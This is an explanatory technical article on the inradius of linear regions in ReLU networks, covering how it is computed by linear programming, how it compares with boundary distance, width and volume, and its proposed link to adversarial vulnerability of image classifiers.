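# Inscribed spheres of linear regions as a measure of region size, and their relation to adversarial vulnerability

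## What is a linear region, and what is its inscribed sphere?

A ReLU network is a neural network built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), functions that leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative numbers with zero. The network divides its input space into finitely many flat-sided pieces called linear regions. On each region, its output is an affine function of the input, meaning a weighted sum of the input's coordinates plus a constant. The inscribed sphere, or insphere, of a linear region is the largest ball that fits inside it. The ball's radius, called the inradius, is a computable measure of how narrow the region is. Researchers are interested in the inradius mostly because of image classifiers, which often classify an image differently after a change too small for a person to notice. Several researchers have suggested that the size of the regions around the data is related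 to this vulnerability.

### From neurons to polytopes

A neuron computes a weighted sum w·x + b of the numbers it receives and outputs max(0, w·x + b). Training sets the weights w and the constant b. The neuron is on where the sum is positive and off everywhere else. For a neuron in the first layer, the inputs at which the sum is zero form a hyperplane, which is a line if the input has two coordinates, a plane if it has three, and in general a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the input space.

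An input's activation pattern is the list of which hidden neurons (those between the input and the output) are on and which are off. Across all inputs with the same pattern, each hidden neuron either always outputs its weighted sum or always outputs zero. Both are affine, and composing affine functions gives another affine function, so the whole network is a single affine function on those inputs.

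The inputs that share a pattern also form a convex set, meaning that the straight segment between any two of them stays inside the set. Each first-layer neuron confines these inputs to one side of a hyperplane. Among the inputs that remain, the second layer's sums are affine in the original input, so each second-layer neuron also confines them to one side of a hyperplane, and the same holds for every later hidden layer. The region is therefore an intersection of half-spaces, which is always convex. *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Wu, 2020) constructs the region around a given input this way, with one linear inequality per hidden neuron. If the inputs are bounded, as pixel values are, the region is a convex polytope, the many-dimensional counterpart of a polygon.

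A neuron in a deeper layer cuts the input space along a boundary made of flat pieces. In *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, Gaines and Bi (2026) draw an example with two inputs, three neurons in the first layer and one in the second. The three first-layer lines cut the plane into 7 regions. The second-layer neuron's zero line bends wherever it crosses one of these lines, closes into a ring, and splits 6 of the 7 regions in two, making 13 in all.

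*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) includes a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, here called u and v, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and no constant terms. The sums in the first layer are u, v and −v. If the first layer outputs a, b and c, the sums in the second layer are −a + b − c, b and c. The network's output is the first of the second layer's outputs minus the second plus the third. Suppose the first two neurons in each layer are on and the third is off. In the first layer, this requires u > 0 and v > 0, and the outputs are u, v and 0. The second layer's sums are then v − u, v and 0, so the pattern also requires v > u. The network's output is therefore (v − u) − v = −u throughout the wedge 0 < u < v.

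### Activation regions and linear regions

Strictly speaking, an activation region is the set of inputs that share a pattern, whereas a linear region is a maximal set of inputs on which the network computes one affine function. For example, the same small network computes max(−v, min(0, −u)) over the whole plane. Its output is −v on three activation regions, the two quadrants with v < 0 and the wedge 0 < v ≤ u, which together form one non-convex linear region. Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in the literature. They count seven activation regions in this network, two of which are half-lines, but only three linear regions under the definitions that don't require convexity.

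Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, describe two ways that activation regions can merge into one linear region. Neighbouring regions may have the same affine function, which takes an unusual coincidence of weights, or an entire layer may be off, so that nothing in the earlier layers can affect the output. They prove that for typical weights most activation regions lie in different linear regions. Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, assume that activation regions and linear regions coincide for all weights outside a set of measure zero. That seems a little too strong, since a layer that is off over a whole patch of input space will usually stay off when the weights change slightly, but the assumption is harmless for most purposes.

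An activation region always lies inside a linear region, so using its inscribed sphere to measure the linear region can underestimate the size but never overestimate it. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) makes the same point about the region around a single input. Zhang and Wu's "linear regions" are activation regions in this strict sense.

### The insphere and the boundary distance

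The centre of a polytope's insphere is the interior point whose distance to the nearest wall is largest, and that distance is the inradius r. Linear programming, a standard optimization method, finds both efficiently.

The boundary distance d_B(x) answers a different question: how far is a given data point x from the nearest edge of its own region? Here the centre of the ball is fixed in advance. If neuron i contributes the wall w_i·x + b_i = 0, written in terms of the network's input, then in ordinary Euclidean distance

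d_B(x) = the minimum over all hidden neurons i of |w_i·x + b_i| / ‖w_i‖.

Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) give this formula in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* and also state it for other ways of measuring distance.

The boundary distance d_B(x) never exceeds the inradius, because the ball of radius d_B(x) around x fits inside the region and the inradius is the radius of the largest ball that fits anywhere in it. In *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019) also distinguish between a ball that can be centred anywhere in a polytope and one with a fixed centre.

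In the small network above, the wedge 0 < u < v is unbounded, so it has no largest ball. If both inputs must lie between 0 and 1, the wedge becomes a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and its inradius is about 0.29. Data points at (0.2, 0.7) and (0.02, 0.7) both lie in this region and so share its inradius, but their boundary distances are 0.2 and 0.02.

For the inequality to apply, both lengths must use the same walls. Zhang and Wu count the limits of the pixel range as walls when they compute the inradius, while the formula of Croce and colleagues includes only walls that come from neurons. If the limits counted as walls, a picture with a pure black background would have a boundary distance of zero, because many of its pixels are already at the lower limit.

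### Adversarial perturbations

A classifier computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. Its decision boundary is the set of inputs where the prediction changes. At the edge of a linear region, by contrast, the affine function changes but the prediction may stay the same. Suppose the small network classifies inputs into two classes, one for outputs above −0.6 and the other for outputs below. At the point (0.2, 0.7), the output is −0.2. The nearest edge of the region is at (0, 0.7), so the boundary distance is 0.2. The output beyond that edge is constantly zero, so the class does not change there. The nearest point of the decision boundary is (0.6, 0.7), at a distance of 0.4. Both distances differ from the region's inradius, which is 0.29.

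An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, usually imperceptibly, to make a classifier get it wrong. The minimal adversarial perturbation is the smallest change that alters the predicted class and leaves a legal input (for instance, an image whose pixel values stay in range). The size of a change is measured with a norm. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. The two can differ greatly in high dimensions. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, a change of 0.1 to every pixel has size 0.1 in ℓ∞ and 2.8 in ℓ2. Zhang and Wu's inradius is a Euclidean length, so it cannot be compared directly with a robustness figure in ℓ∞.

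Finding the minimal perturbation exactly is hard. Jordan and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete for the ℓ∞ norm, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case. In practice, researchers use two approaches.

Researchers find an upper bound on the minimal perturbation by attacking the network. The most common attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, then moves the input back within the permitted distance of the original. If the attack finds a misclassified input, the minimal perturbation is no larger than the one found, but if it finds nothing, a better attack might still succeed. Robust accuracy is the share of test points that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack of a stated size.

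For a lower bound, they look for a certificate, a proof that no perturbation under a stated size changes the prediction at a given input. The gap between the upper and lower bounds can be very large. Croce and colleagues tested an MNIST classifier after adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images. Their attacks, with changes of up to 0.1 in ℓ∞, raised its error on 1,000 test images to only 3.0%, but their certification methods could not certify any of those images. The network may well have been robust on nearly all of them.

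### Manifold, decision and adversarial regions

A trained network has too many linear regions to measure them all, and regions differ depending on where they lie. Zhang and Wu therefore sampled three kinds of region.

The manifold region is the linear region that contains a test point. It is the whole polytope around that point, in all 784 dimensions for MNIST, and includes inputs that look nothing like a digit. Despite its name, it is not a patch of the data manifold, the thin curved surface on which researchers often picture real images lying within the much larger space of all possible pixel values.

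To find a decision region, they drew a straight line from a test point to the mean image of another class. They then looked for the point furthest along the line that the network still assigned to the test point's class, and took the linear region around it, which contains the decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the mean of a class no longer counts as a member of that class, so they used a randomly chosen image from another class instead. (Jordan and colleagues use "decision region" for something else, the set of all inputs that receive the same label as a given point.)

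The same search finds an adversarial region when the line runs from the test point to an adversarial example that PGD produced from that point. This region therefore contains the part of the decision boundary that an attack along that line would cross.

### The conjecture

The conjecture is easy to state: if the linear regions around a network's data are small, adversarial perturbations lie close by.

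The idea that small linear regions make a network vulnerable comes partly from a result about provable robustness. Croce and colleagues showed that a network is guaranteed to be robust at a data point if the point is far from both the edge of its linear region and the decision boundary. They observed that normally trained networks have regions too small for this guarantee to be useful, and proposed a training method that enlarges them. A small region weakens this particular guarantee, but it doesn't imply that an adversarial example is nearby. Their results still made it tempting to infer that networks with small regions aren't robust, because the networks with enlarged regions resisted attack better than the normally trained ones.

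Zhang and Wu measured inradii and found that they can differ greatly between networks with similar accuracy, depending on how the networks were trained. They suggested that these differences may influence adversarial robustness, but did not test this. They used PGD only to locate adversarial regions, and at the end of the paper they leave open how regions relate to network behaviour.

Patel and Montúfar credit Croce and colleagues with suggesting that region size is connected to robustness, and ask whether the density of regions near the data can account for it. Most recently, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* that late in training the data points come to lie in larger regions, further from the edges, and that adversarial robustness rises at the same time.

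These papers measure region size in different ways. Croce and colleagues use the boundary distance, Zhang and Wu use the inradius, and the two later papers use local complexity, the density of region boundaries near the data. The conjecture could hold for one of these measures and fail for another. For example, a data point very near the boundary of a region with a large inradius has a tiny boundary distance, so the conjecture gives opposite predictions for that point depending on which of these two measures is used.

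## How is the inradius computed?

Running the network once on any input inside a region produces the linear inequalities that define the region. Solving a linear program, which maximizes a linear quantity under linear constraints, then gives the largest ball that fits inside the region, and the radius of that ball is the inradius.

### The inequalities, layer by layer

For an input x*, such as a test image, each hidden neuron i computes a pre-activation h_i(x*), the weighted sum that goes into the ReLU. Let s_i be +1 if the neuron is on and −1 if it is off. The region around x* is the set of inputs at which every pre-activation has the same sign as at x*.

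Zhang and Wu work through the layers in order, because each layer's pre-activations are affine on the inputs that share x*'s on/off states in all earlier layers.

An affine function is fully determined by its gradient and its value at one point. Within the set left by the earlier layers, then, h_i(x) = h_i(x*) + ∇h_i(x*)·(x − x*), where the gradient is with respect to the network's input. Requiring this to have the sign s_i gives

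w_i·x + b_i ≥ 0, where w_i = s_i ∇h_i(x*) and b_i = s_i (h_i(x*) − ∇h_i(x*)·x*).

Multiplying by s_i makes every w_i point into the region. A deeper-layer neuron's true boundary bends outside the set where this formula holds, while the inequality extends the boundary as a hyperplane. The difference doesn't matter, because the earlier layers' inequalities already exclude the inputs where the two disagree.

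Croce and colleagues compute all the gradients in one pass through the network. The gradients of the first layer are the rows of its weight matrix W⁽¹⁾. Replacing the rows of inactive neurons with zeros, then multiplying by W⁽²⁾, gives the gradients of the second layer. The same two steps give the gradients of each later layer. The constants are computed in the same way, with each layer's biases added. Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021) use the same recursion in *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* and call it "zero masking".

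For an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, the extra work takes several hundred times as many multiplications as an ordinary pass (about 1.6 billion compared with 3 million), although Croce and colleagues describe it as small by comparison. The number is so much higher because the second and third layers now multiply a matrix with 784 columns rather than a single vector. A modern processor still does this in well under a second.

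The small network with inputs u and v shows what comes out. At the point (0.2, 0.7), its six hidden neurons give these inequalities:

| Layer | Pre-activation near the point | State | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u | on | u ≥ 0 |
| 1 | v | on | v ≥ 0 |
| 1 | −v | off | v ≥ 0 |
| 2 | v − u | on | v − u ≥ 0 |
| 2 | v | on | v ≥ 0 |
| 2 | 0 | off | 0 ≥ 0 |

Only two of the six inequalities, u ≥ 0 and v ≥ u, matter. Together they imply v ≥ 0, and the last inequality holds for every input.

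### The linear program

Suppose a ball has centre c and radius r. Its point nearest to wall i is c − r w_i/‖w_i‖, where ‖w_i‖ is the Euclidean length of w_i. The whole ball satisfies the wall's inequality exactly when this one point does, which means that w_i·c − r‖w_i‖ + b_i ≥ 0. To find the insphere, Zhang and Wu therefore choose c and r to

maximize r

subject to w_i·c − r‖w_i‖ + b_i ≥ 0 for every hidden neuron i,

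and MIN + r ≤ c_j ≤ MAX − r for every pixel j,

where MIN and MAX are the limits of the pixel range. The lengths ‖w_i‖ are known numbers by this stage, so every constraint is linear in c and r, and a standard solver finds the true maximum rather than an approximation that depends on where it starts. The radius it returns is unique, but the centre may not be. In a long rectangle, for instance, the largest ball can slide along the middle.

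The pixel limits ensure that a largest ball exists. In a network without biases, every region is a cone (*Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties*, 2026), and a cone with any interior contains balls of every size, because scaling up a ball inside it gives a bigger ball that is also inside it. Zhang and Wu set all biases to zero before training, so at that point only the pixel limits kept their inradii finite. Gaines and Bi found unbounded regions even in trained networks with biases, and in their two classification tasks, the regions that contained training data were unbounded more often than the rest.

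The limits on pixel values also cap the inradius. Zhang and Wu scaled pixel values to run from −1 to 1, so no inradius in their experiments can exceed 1, however few neurons have boundaries nearby. The same network with pixels scaled from 0 to 1 would have inradii half as large.

### A worked example

Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and one hidden layer of three neurons whose pre-activations are x₁, x₂ and 12 − 3x₁ − 4x₂. The region where all three are on is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 3), and sides of length 3, 4 and 5. (*Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* also uses a triangle cut out by three neurons as its illustration.) Ignoring any limits on the inputs, the constraints on a ball with centre (c₁, c₂) are

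c₁ − r ≥ 0,

c₂ − r ≥ 0,

12 − 3c₁ − 4c₂ − 5r ≥ 0.

The 5 in the last line is the length of the vector (−3, −4). Adding three times the first constraint and four times the second to the third cancels c₁ and c₂ and leaves 12 − 12r ≥ 0, so r can be at most 1. The ball of radius 1 centred at (1, 1) satisfies all three constraints and touches all three sides, so the inradius is 1.

The inradius in this example does not depend on the affine function the network computes on the triangle or on the class it predicts. Both depend on the output layer, which the linear program does not include. Two networks with the same hidden layers but different output weights therefore have identical inradii.

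### The boundary distance needs no linear program

In the formula for the boundary distance d_B(x), |w_i·x + b_i| is the absolute value of neuron i's pre-activation at x, and ‖w_i‖ is the length of its gradient. One pass through the network gives both, so no solver is needed:

d_B(x) = the minimum over hidden neurons i of |h_i(x)| / ‖∇h_i(x)‖.

At the data point (0.2, 1.5) in the triangle, the pre-activations are 0.2, 1.5 and 5.4, and their gradients have lengths 1, 1 and 5. Dividing each pre-activation by its gradient's length gives distances to the three walls of 0.2, 1.5 and 1.08. The smallest distance is d_B, so d_B is 0.2, a fifth of the inradius. The division is necessary because multiplying a neuron's weights and bias by ten makes its pre-activation ten times larger without moving its wall.

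To compute distance in another ℓp norm, the formula uses the dual norm of the gradient, ℓq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Croce and colleagues prove this with Hölder's inequality, which says that a perturbation δ changes w·x by at most ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p, and that some choice of δ reaches this bound. For the ℓ∞ norm, the dual is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values. In the triangle, 12 − 3x₁ − 4x₂ equals 5 at the point (1, 1), and raising both inputs by t lowers it by 7t. The sloping side is therefore 5/7 ≈ 0.71 away in ℓ∞, compared with 1 in Euclidean distance.

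The same substitution in the linear program gives the largest ℓ∞ ball in a region, which is a cube (a square in two dimensions). Replacing the 5 with 7 in the triangle's last constraint gives 12 − 14r ≥ 0, so this version of the inradius is 6/7 ≈ 0.86. The gap between the two versions can be much wider for images, because with 784 pixels the ℓ1 norm of a gradient can be up to 28 times its Euclidean length.

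### Redundant inequalities

An inequality is redundant if the others already imply it, like each of the three copies of v ≥ 0 in the small network. Redundant inequalities don't affect the inradius, because any ball that satisfies the other inequalities also satisfies the redundant one. They don't affect the distance from a data point to the boundary either, because the straight path from the point to a redundant hyperplane reaches a real wall before or at the hyperplane.

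Removing redundant inequalities takes much more computation than leaving them in. To test inequality k, Zhang and Wu minimize w_k·x + b_k subject to all the other inequalities, with inequality k loosened by 1. If the minimum is still at least zero, inequality k is redundant. Each test is a linear program about as large as the one that gives the inradius, and a network with 3,072 hidden neurons needs 3,072 tests. Zhang and Wu skipped this step even when they studied the angles between a region's walls, where it would have been informative. They included every neuron's hyperplane, whether or not it formed part of the boundary.

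Gaines and Bi proved that, for almost all weights, the regions of a fully connected ReLU network with d inputs have at most 2d faces on average, however wide or deep the network is. For MNIST, 2d is 1,568, so in a network with 3,072 hidden neurons, about half the inequalities or more are redundant in an average region. Regions around real images may have fewer redundant inequalities, because on all three datasets that Gaines and Bi examined, regions that contained training points tended to have more than 2d faces.

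### The size of the problem in practice

Zhang and Wu's MNIST networks had three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each, which gives 3,072 inequalities, one per neuron. The lower and upper limits on the 784 pixels add 1,568, making 4,640 in all. The linear program has 785 unknowns, the radius and the 784 coordinates of the centre. This is a moderate size, but each region needs its own linear program because the gradients change from one region to the next.

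Their CIFAR-10 network was larger, with three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. The layer sizes they list add up to 12,512 hidden neurons. An image has 3,072 colour values, so the program has 18,656 inequalities and 3,073 unknowns. Zhang and Wu identify the heavy computation needed for deeper and larger networks as a problem for future research. The boundary distance takes much less computation, and Croce and colleagues were able to compute it repeatedly during training.

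### Other layers and activation functions

The method works for convolutional ReLU networks as well as fully connected ones. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at many positions in an image, so it is an affine layer in which most weights are zero. Each filter at each position counts as a separate neuron with its own inequality.

Batch normalization rescales each neuron's pre-activation using a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. During training, these come from the current batch of images, so an image's pre-activations depend on the other images in the batch, and the image has no fixed region. At inference, once the network is trained, μ and σ are constants, as are the learned scale γ and shift β. The layer then replaces h with γ(h − μ)/σ + β, which can be folded into the neuron's weights and bias. *AffineLens* (Wei, Qi and colleagues, 2026) handles batch normalization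 this way and also includes residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The sum of two affine functions is affine, so the addition creates no new walls.

A max-pooling layer passes on the largest value in each group of neurons. The network stays affine only while the same neuron in each group has the largest value, so each group adds one inequality for every other neuron in it, or three for a group of four. Zhang and Wu avoided these extra inequalities in their CIFAR-10 network by replacing max-pooling with convolutions that move two pixels at a time.

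A neuron's gradient can be zero throughout a region, typically because every neuron that feeds into it is off. Its inequality then reduces to b_i ≥ 0, which always holds because b_i is the absolute value of a constant pre-activation. Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, also treat such constraints as trivially satisfied. The linear program can include this inequality unchanged, but the boundary-distance formula would divide by zero, so the minimum must exclude these neurons. The last neuron in the small network is an example, since its pre-activation and gradient are both zero throughout the region.

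A network with smooth activation functions, such as the sigmoid, curves everywhere, so it has no linear regions to measure. Zhang and Wu suggest replacing the smooth function with a piecewise linear approximation, but the resulting inradius is that of the approximating network and depends on the number of pieces in the approximation. They also consider "soft" regions, in which every neuron is linear to within some tolerance. These regions may not be convex, and the linear program only works for convex ones.

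### Finding every region

Computing the inradius of the region around one image does not depend on knowing any other region. But describing the full distribution of inradii in a network requires finding all of its regions, which is feasible only for small networks.

Most tools for finding linear regions start with the region around some input, use one linear program per neuron to find which neurons form its walls, and cross each wall by switching that neuron's state. They repeat this from each new region until no unvisited neighbours remain. This avoids checking all 2ⁿ on/off patterns of n neurons, many of which no input produces. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) adds that many of the patterns that inputs do produce occur only far outside a system's real operating range. The algorithm in *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip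 Connections* (2025) starts from a chosen pattern instead of an input, so finding every region means going through the patterns one by one. Its worked example has two inputs and four hidden neurons.

In 2022, Vincent and Schwager analysed an image-based control system for taxiing aircraft that had about 100,000 regions. The largest complete enumerations since then have reached millions of regions. Gaines and Bi found about 5 million on average in networks with five inputs and four hidden layers of 16 neurons. With 128 neurons and eight inputs, they stopped after 8 million regions without completing the search. For MNIST and CIFAR-10 they analysed only the last few layers, treating a hidden representation with 5 or 10 dimensions as the input.

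AffineLens comes closest of these tools to measuring the inradius, because it solves the largest-ball program for every region it finds. Wei and colleagues use the ball's centre as a representative point guaranteed to lie inside the region, but their experiments report the number of regions rather than the radii. They counted 2,149,855 regions in a network with five inputs and a single hidden layer of 64 neurons, and 2,294,901 in one with four inputs and four layers of 32. For convolutional networks, they show only two-dimensional projections. They acknowledge that the number of regions and the repeated linear programs limit the method for large networks and high-dimensional inputs.

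The fastest tool may be the one that Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) built in *Hyperlyve* to prove that control systems are stable. It searches separate branches in parallel, and they report that it is more than 150 times faster than competing tools. It returns each region as a list of half-spaces, the form the inradius program needs, whereas an earlier method that runs on graphics processors returns its corners.

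Even a 150-fold speed-up doesn't make it feasible to enumerate the regions of networks that take images as input. In Wei and colleagues' single-layer network with 64 neurons, going from four inputs to five multiplied the number of regions by 11. At that rate, the speed-up allows about two more input dimensions, and MNIST has 784. The theoretical guarantees don't make enumeration feasible either. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) enumerates all activation regions to check a network's properties, with a running time that grows as the width raised to the product of the number of hidden layers and the input dimension. For Zhang and Wu's MNIST networks, this bound is far larger than 2³⁰⁷², the number of conceivable on/off patterns.

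Counting regions along a straight line takes much less computation, because the problem has only one dimension regardless of how many inputs the network has. *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) computes this count exactly. The points where the line crosses between regions also give the line's length inside each region, but this length is a poor substitute for the inradius. In the 3-4-5 triangle, whose insphere has a diameter of 2, a line can stay inside for a distance of only 0.1 if it clips a corner, or almost 5 if it runs close to the longest side.

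## What does the inradius say about a region's size, and what does it miss?

The inradius measures how narrow a region is, but not how far it extends or how much volume it has. In 784 dimensions, these three quantities can differ by enormous factors. Zhang and Wu treat a small insphere as a sign that a region is narrow, but say that such a region is not always small.

### Narrowness, extent and volume

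The pixel box [−1, 1]⁷⁸⁴ contains every legal MNIST image on Zhang and Wu's scale. The largest ball inside it has radius 1, because each wall is 1 away from the centre. But the corners are √784 = 28 away from the centre, so the box's diameter (the greatest distance between any two of its points) is 56. The ball fills only about one part in 10⁸⁸⁹ of the box's volume.

Inradius can rank two regions in the opposite order from diameter and volume. Suppose that two neurons cut a thin slab out of the box by confining the first pixel to values between −0.01 and 0.01. The slab's inradius is 0.01, but its diameter is still almost 56. A cube with sides half as long as the box's has an inradius of 0.5, fifty times the slab's, but its diameter is only 28, and its volume is smaller than the slab's by a factor of about 10²³⁴.

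Two walls alone determine the slab's inradius. For any region of an MNIST network, 785 or fewer of the inequalities (one for each unknown in the linear program) are enough to determine the inradius. Deleting the others would not change it, even though they may determine how far the region extends.

Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, measure size and elongation separately. They slice the input space of seven MNIST networks along the plane through images of a zero, a one and a two. For each piece of the slice, they record the area and the eccentricity, which is 0 if the piece's bounding box is square and approaches 1 as the box becomes longer and thinner. The average area ranges from 0.10 to 0.40 across the networks, but the average eccentricity only ranges from 0.74 to 0.80, so the networks with larger pieces don't have noticeably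 rounder ones.

These two numbers can't replace the inradius. The sides of the bounding box are parallel to the slice's axes, so a thin sliver that runs diagonally has a square box and an eccentricity of 0. A slice also shows only two of the 784 dimensions. A slice that runs along the slab described above would make the slab look as wide as the pixel box.

### Inradius and minimal width

The minimal width w of a region is the smallest distance between two parallel hyperplanes that have the whole region between them. It is at least 2r, because the insphere has to fit between the hyperplanes too. Steinhagen's inequality, a classical theorem about convex shapes, limits w from above. In d dimensions,

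w ≤ 2√d · r if d is odd, and

w ≤ 2(d + 1)/√(d + 2) · r if d is even.

The 3-4-5 triangle has an inradius of 1 and a minimal width of 2.4, which is the distance from its right-angled corner to its longest side. In two dimensions, the inequality allows a minimal width of up to 3 times the inradius. For MNIST, where d = 784, the limit is 2 × 785/√786, or about 56 times the inradius, so a region with an inradius of 0.01 has a minimal width between 0.02 and 0.56. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 inputs, the limit is about 111 times the inradius.

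The shape that reaches the limit is the regular simplex, the many-dimensional counterpart of the equilateral triangle, with d + 1 corners that are all equally far apart. *On the Width of the Regular n-Simplex* (2023) proves that if the edges have length 1 and d is even, the width is √(2(d + 1)/(d(d + 2))). The inradius is 1/√(2d(d + 1)). For d = 784, the width is about 0.0505 and the inradius is about 0.0009, which is 56 times smaller.

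In a shape that is symmetric about its centre, such as the slab or the box, every wall has a parallel wall on the opposite side, so the minimal width is exactly 2r. A small inradius can come from two parallel walls that are close together, or from hundreds of walls facing different directions, no two of which are both parallel and close together. The inradius alone doesn't distinguish between these cases.

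### Volume

Volume is hard to compute, though it may seem a more natural measure of size than the inradius. Dyer and Frieze (1988), in *On the Complexity of Computing the Volume of a Polyhedron*, show that finding a polytope's volume from its list of walls is as hard as computing the permanent of a matrix. The problem is therefore #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP (for example, counting the ways to satisfy a logical formula). Zhang and Wu cite this result when they use an informal measure of size instead of volume.

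The result applies only to exact volumes. *Volume*, an entry in an online catalogue of polytope problems, also lists a randomized method by Dyer, Frieze and Kannan that estimates the volume to within any chosen percentage of the true value, with probability at least 3/4. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the input and the precision required. Exact computation takes polynomial time if the number of dimensions is fixed, so volumes are a realistic option for networks with only a few inputs.

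Even if volumes were easy to compute, they would be a poor measure of narrowness in high dimensions, because shrinking a region slightly in every direction can reduce its volume more than making it extremely thin in one. Shrinking a 784-dimensional region by 1% in every direction divides its volume by about 2,600. Squashing the pixel box into the slab makes it a hundred times thinner in one direction but divides its volume by only 100.

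### Where the insphere lies

The linear program places the ball where the region has the most room, which may not be near the image used to find the region. For MNIST, the centre of the ball is always many radii away from a typical image. The argument below follows from Zhang and Wu's linear program but is not one of their results.

Most of an MNIST image is background. *Spatially-sparse convolutional neural networks* (2014) gives an average of 150 non-zero pixels per image, which leaves 634 of the 784 at the lower limit. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) gives an average background share of 81.3%, or about 637 pixels. On Zhang and Wu's scale, a background pixel has the value −1.

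The linear program requires every coordinate of the centre c to be at least −1 + r and at most 1 − r. At each background pixel, the centre therefore differs from the image x by at least r. If k pixels of the image are at either limit of the range, adding up the squares of these differences gives

‖c − x‖ ≥ r√k.

With k = 634, the centre is at least 25r from the image, or at least 2.5 if the inradius r is 0.1. The image is therefore outside the ball, at least 24r from its nearest point. If several balls tie for largest, the bound applies to all of them. The bound is uninformative for a photograph in which no pixel is at a limit, because k is then zero.

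The centre may still look much like the image. With an inradius of 0.1, each background pixel has to brighten by at least 5% of the full range, which could only turn a black background dark grey. But these small differences add up over hundreds of pixels when measured by Euclidean distance, which is how both the inradius and the boundary distance are measured.

A large inradius doesn't show that the image is far from the region's boundary. A small inradius is more informative, but less so than the inequality d_B(x) ≤ r suggests, because the pixel limits count as boundaries in the inradius but not in d_B(x).

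A single neuron can make the inradius much smaller than the boundary distance. Suppose the neuron switches when the combined brightness of the 634 background pixels passes a threshold, and its hyperplane is at a distance of 1 from the image. If no other neuron cuts the space nearby, the boundary distance is 1. But the insphere has to fit between the hyperplane and the corner of the pixel box where the image sits, so the inradius is only 1/(1 + √634), or about 0.038, roughly 1/26 of the boundary distance.

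For every MNIST image whose region has an inradius r below 1, the distance d_B(x) to the nearest neuron's boundary is at most 29r. To show this for any radius ρ up to 1, we move each pixel that is within ρ of a limit inwards until it is exactly ρ away. This moves the image by at most 28ρ, and a ball of radius ρ around the new point stays inside the pixel box. Every point of this ball is within 29ρ of the original image. If no neuron has a boundary that close, the ball fits inside the region, so the inradius is at least ρ, which gives the bound. An inradius of 0.001 guarantees that a neuron's boundary lies within 0.029 of the image, whereas an inradius of 0.04 only guarantees one within 1.16.

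### Other measures of region size

Researchers have also measured region size, or the density of regions, in several other ways.

| Measure | What it measures | Cost | What it misses | Does it describe the surroundings of a data point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary distance | Distance from the point to the nearest edge of its region | One pass with gradients | Everything beyond the nearest edge | Yes |
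| Inradius | Room at the region's roomiest spot | One linear program per region | Extent, volume and the point's position | Only if it is very small |
| Farthest reach | Distance from the point to the farthest part of its region | Hard to find exactly, but optimization gives bounds | How close the nearest edge is | No |
| Region count in a neighbourhood | Number of regions within a chosen radius | Moderate for an upper bound | Sizes and shapes of the regions | Yes, at that radius |
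| Boundary crossings along a path | Number of edges that a line or curve meets | Low | Everything off the path | Only along a path that passes near it |
| Local complexity | Density of boundaries near the data | Gradients at sampled points | Differences between data points | On average over the data |

The farthest reach is hard to compute because the farthest point of a polytope is always one of its corners, and there can be too many corners to check. The pixel box alone has 2⁷⁸⁴. Zhang and Wu use a substitute they call distortion. For each of the ten classes, they find the point in the region where the network gives that class its highest probability, and take the distance from the test image to the farthest of these ten points. All ten lie in the region, so the distortion never exceeds the farthest reach, but it may be much smaller. It also depends on the output layer, so two networks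 with identical regions can have different distortions. An upper bound on the reach can be computed from the lowest and highest value of each pixel within the region, which takes 1,568 linear programs to find.

Counting regions shows how finely a network divides the input space, but exact counts are hard to compute. *Estimation and Comparison of Linear Regions for ReLU Networks* (2022) proves that deciding whether a network has more than a given number of linear regions is NP-hard. *Bounding the Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (Zhu, Lin and Tang, 2020) instead computes an upper bound on the number of regions in a ball around a data point. It works through the layers, bounding how much each neuron's pre-activation can change inside the ball. If C neurons might switch on or off, the ball intersects at most 2^C regions. If C is zero, the whole ball lies in one region,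 so the distance from the data point to the region's boundary is at least the ball's radius.

The bound can be very loose. Ten parallel hyperplanes divide a ball into at most 11 regions, but the bound would be 1,024. Zhu and colleagues say the running time for s layers of m neurons is proportional to m²s, but their algorithm adds up gradient vectors of length m, which seems to make it m³s. They tested the algorithm on MNIST zeros and fours reduced to 6 × 6 pixels, using balls of radius 0.4. Balls around training images tended to have higher bounds than balls around arbitrary points. This may mean that they contain more regions, or only that more neurons could have switched inside them.

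Zhang and Wu count nearby regions by sampling. They start from each of 1,000 test images and move up to 0.2 in each of 100 random directions, chosen to run parallel to the decision boundaries of the image's own region. The number of distinct regions they find is a lower bound on the number within 0.2 of the image.

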